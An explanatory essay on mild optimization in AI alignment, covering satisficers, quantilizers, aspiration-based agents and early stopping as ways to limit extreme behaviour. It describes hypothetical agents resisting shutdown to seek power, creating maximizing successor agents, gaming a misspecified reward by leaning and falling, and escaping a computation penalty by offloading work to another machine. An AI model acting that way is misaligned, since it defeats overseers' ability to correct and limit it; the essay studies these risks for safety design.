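Limiting the utility doesn't make the agent moderate either. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, considers a machine whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing from a second pink car. But a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success has higher expected utility than one with 0.999, so the machine may keep using energy and materials to make failure less likely.

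Armstrong's first argument therefore applies to agents with a target for expected utility, but it shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to them, not that they would prefer it to other ways of reaching the target.

### When many actions are acceptable

By 2015 Armstrong had come to the same view. He wrote that the real problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined. He imagined one that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes a single paperclip. It could meet that target in many ways. It could press the button, or it could turn itself into a maximizer of almost anything, as long as the button still got pressed. It could also send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button, or write an enormous Harry Potter story and make people on Reddit think of creative ways to press it.

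One commenter asked why the agent would do any of these things unless it gained utility from them. If it liked writing stories, it would do the minimum of paperclip work and spend the rest of its time writing. That prediction is sensible for a person with a dull job, but it relies on preferences that Armstrong's satisficer doesn't have. A designer who wants the agent to do as little as possible has to build that in.

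In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Armstrong listed some properties that such an agent should have. For example, it shouldn't have large effects for small gains in utility, give effective help to a maximizer with the same goal, or effectively resist an agent with the opposite goal.

A commenter on that post described a simpler remedy. Anyone can predict a satisficer's choice exactly if they know how it rates solutions, what standard it applies, and the order in which it considers them. The designer can make the choice safer by having it consider low-effort solutions with few side effects first. For a machine that keeps a room at the right brightness, adjusting the curtains would come very early in the order, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that the machine would almost certainly never consider it.

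The difficulty is measuring side effects. Another commenter observed that "make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" might take nearly the same effort. If the agent considers plans in an order based on effort alone, it could reach the second plan first.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which chooses among good actions at random in a way that limits how often it does anything unusual. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design. The quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top part of the distribution, and draws from that part at random.

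Let γ(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and *q* the fraction the agent keeps. The kept actions had a total probability of *q*, so scaling them up to 1 multiplies each probability by 1/*q*. The agent therefore takes any action *a* with probability at most γ(*a*)/*q*. If *h(a)* is the harm from *a*, and is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

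A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of the trusted distribution causes at most ten times as much expected harm as drawing from the whole distribution, and the limit rises to a hundred times for the top hundredth.

Suppose the delivery firm's dispatchers would, one time in a thousand, choose a plan that blocks a hospital's ambulance bay. The plan does €10,000 of harm, but the firm's program counts only wages and fuel, and by that measure the plan is the best.

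| How the firm chooses its plan | Chance of blocking the bay | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the dispatchers | 0.1% | €10 |
| Quantilizer, top tenth | 1% | €100 |
| Quantilizer, top hundredth | 10% | €1,000 |
| Maximizer | 100% | €10,000 |

The quantilizer works without any information about the ambulance bay. It also addresses Armstrong's first argument. Building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice, but the quantilizer will rarely build one if people hardly ever do.

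However, the limit is low only if the distribution's own expected harm is low. If every plan in the top tenth blocks the bay, the quantilizer always blocks it. The limit still holds, because dispatchers who did this one time in ten would already be causing €1,000 of expected harm. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason for caution is that the factors multiply, so an agent that draws from the top tenth in each of three successive choices can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely.

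A distribution that treats all outcomes alike offers little protection. Suppose a machine can reach one outcome by letting people switch it off and two others by staying on. A maximizer stays on in four of the six possible rankings of these outcomes. An agent that picks at random between its top two outcomes also stays on with probability two thirds, averaged over the six rankings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) develops this kind of argument for several decision rules, including quantilizers. A distribution based on people who nearly always let the machine be switched off would give a different result.

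Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds. He divided an agent's true performance into the reward its designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the hidden part can do limited good but unlimited harm. If both the good and the harm are unlimited, copying the demonstrations is the only approach that gives any guarantee.

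Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward was misleading. In one, a jumping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximize the reward leaned over and fell. The quantilizers learned only from the human demonstrations with the highest stated reward. They performed the intended task better than the maximizing agents in all three cases.

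In the robot task, a quantilizer that used the top hundredth of the demonstrations clearly beat copying all of them. In the other two tasks, a car between hills and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying, even though pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a flawed reward, but only weakly support it over imitation. The quantilizers learned from only a sample of demonstrations and only approximated the rule that the guarantee covers.

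### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

A satisficer that has to get at least three apples could still buy every apple in town. An aspiration-based agent has to bring the expected total to a given value, or into a given range, so overshooting counts as failure. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) develops a version with several targets at once.

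With one target, the agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. It can reach any target between them by choosing at random between the two extreme plans, with suitable probabilities. That would be a terrible method, because a machine told to restore the climate's earlier average temperature might toss a coin between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

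In the actual method, the agent looks for less extreme actions. At each step, it picks one action whose expected total is at or above the target and another whose expected total is at or below it. It chooses between them with probabilities that make the average expected total equal the target, then passes an adjusted target to the next step.

Suppose a shopping agent wants three apples on average, and the market sells them in packs of three, with a limit of two packs. If the agent walks, it always arrives in time and can meet the target by buying one pack. If it takes the tram, it arrives before closing time only two times in three, so it has to average 4.5 apples when it does arrive. It can do this by tossing a coin to choose between one pack and two, which leaves it with zero, three or six apples with equal probability and also meets the target.

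Because many plans meet the target, the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues propose using rules of thumb about safety, but good ones are hard to find. In one example from the same line of research, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. A rule meant to keep its targets away from the extremes makes it pick six on each of the first two days. A rule meant to keep each day's harvest moderate makes it do nothing for four days, pick two apples on the fifth, and pick six on each of the last two. Under either rule, the agent looks only one step ahead and ends up taking the extreme actions the rule was supposed to prevent.

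The guarantee also requires a model that correctly predicts the results of actions. A target can be too high to be safe even if the agent never exceeds it, since an agent that wants exactly a few trillion paperclips could still come into conflict with people. The designers present the method as one possible ingredient of a safe agent. They have not yet solved the problem of an agent reaching its target by getting another agent to maximize something.

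### Whether stopping early makes an agent moderate

Stopping early limits the harm an optimizer does in one special case, when the agent draws plans at random from a trusted distribution and takes the first one above a threshold. It then chooses each plan with exactly the same probability as a quantilizer whose *q* equals the share of plans above the threshold.

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes a similar problem, in which a machine sells tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1 and pays out the highest number the player has drawn. The player should stop buying once a ticket reaches the house seller's threshold, which is 1 − √(2*c*) if each ticket costs *c*. The table applies this threshold to plans whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

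| Cost of examining a plan | Plans the agent accepts | Plans examined, on average | Most expected harm, relative to the trusted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | top 20% | 5 | 5 times |
| 0.0002 | top 2% | 50 | 50 times |
| 0.000002 | top 0.2% | 500 | 500 times |

When analysis becomes a hundred times faster, the limit on harm becomes ten times looser. The agent then behaves more like a maximizer, even though its goal and its rule for stopping haven't changed, so someone who tested it on a slow computer would have learned little about how it behaves on a fast one.

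The agent also has a reason to want the fast computer. It expects a net value of 0.8 from each decision at a cost of 0.02 per plan, and 0.98 at a cost of 0.0002. The fast computer is therefore worth up to 0.18 per decision to the agent. If the agent makes millions of decisions, it could have good reason to spend a lot of money or effort on more computing power.

Most heuristic searches don't draw from a trusted distribution, so even these loose limits don't apply. Within a few steps, tabu search may reach a plan that no dispatcher would think of. A short search can also find a plan with enormous effects. Arbital's car-painting machine, for example, might come across an easy solution that happens to turn whole galaxies into pink cars. An agent that limits its search effort would have no reason to look further if that plan rated highly enough.

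Taylor et al. (2016) quote Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimizing some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Stopping early doesn't reliably prevent this. A commenter on Armstrong's post about limited satisficers noted that accepting a result close to the maximum may give the variables the agent doesn't care about even more room to vary. The council had this problem with its three routes, because the firm's program gave no weight to the school.

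*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* nevertheless suggests deliberately penalizing an agent for computation. If computation greatly reduces the agent's utility, the agent should accept the first plan that is good enough, and in some tasks it might switch itself off when further work isn't worth the computation. Because the agent searches less, it might also be less likely to discover a way round the penalty, provided there are plenty of acceptable plans that don't interfere with it.

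The post calls these arguments rough and describes how they could fail. An agent might hand its computing to another machine that the penalty doesn't cover. It could then think without penalty, and would go back to maximizing. If it had a 1% chance of finding such an escape at each step, it would have a 63% chance of finding one within 100 steps. To keep the chance below 5% over 1,000 steps, the designer would have to reduce the chance at each step to about one in 20,000.
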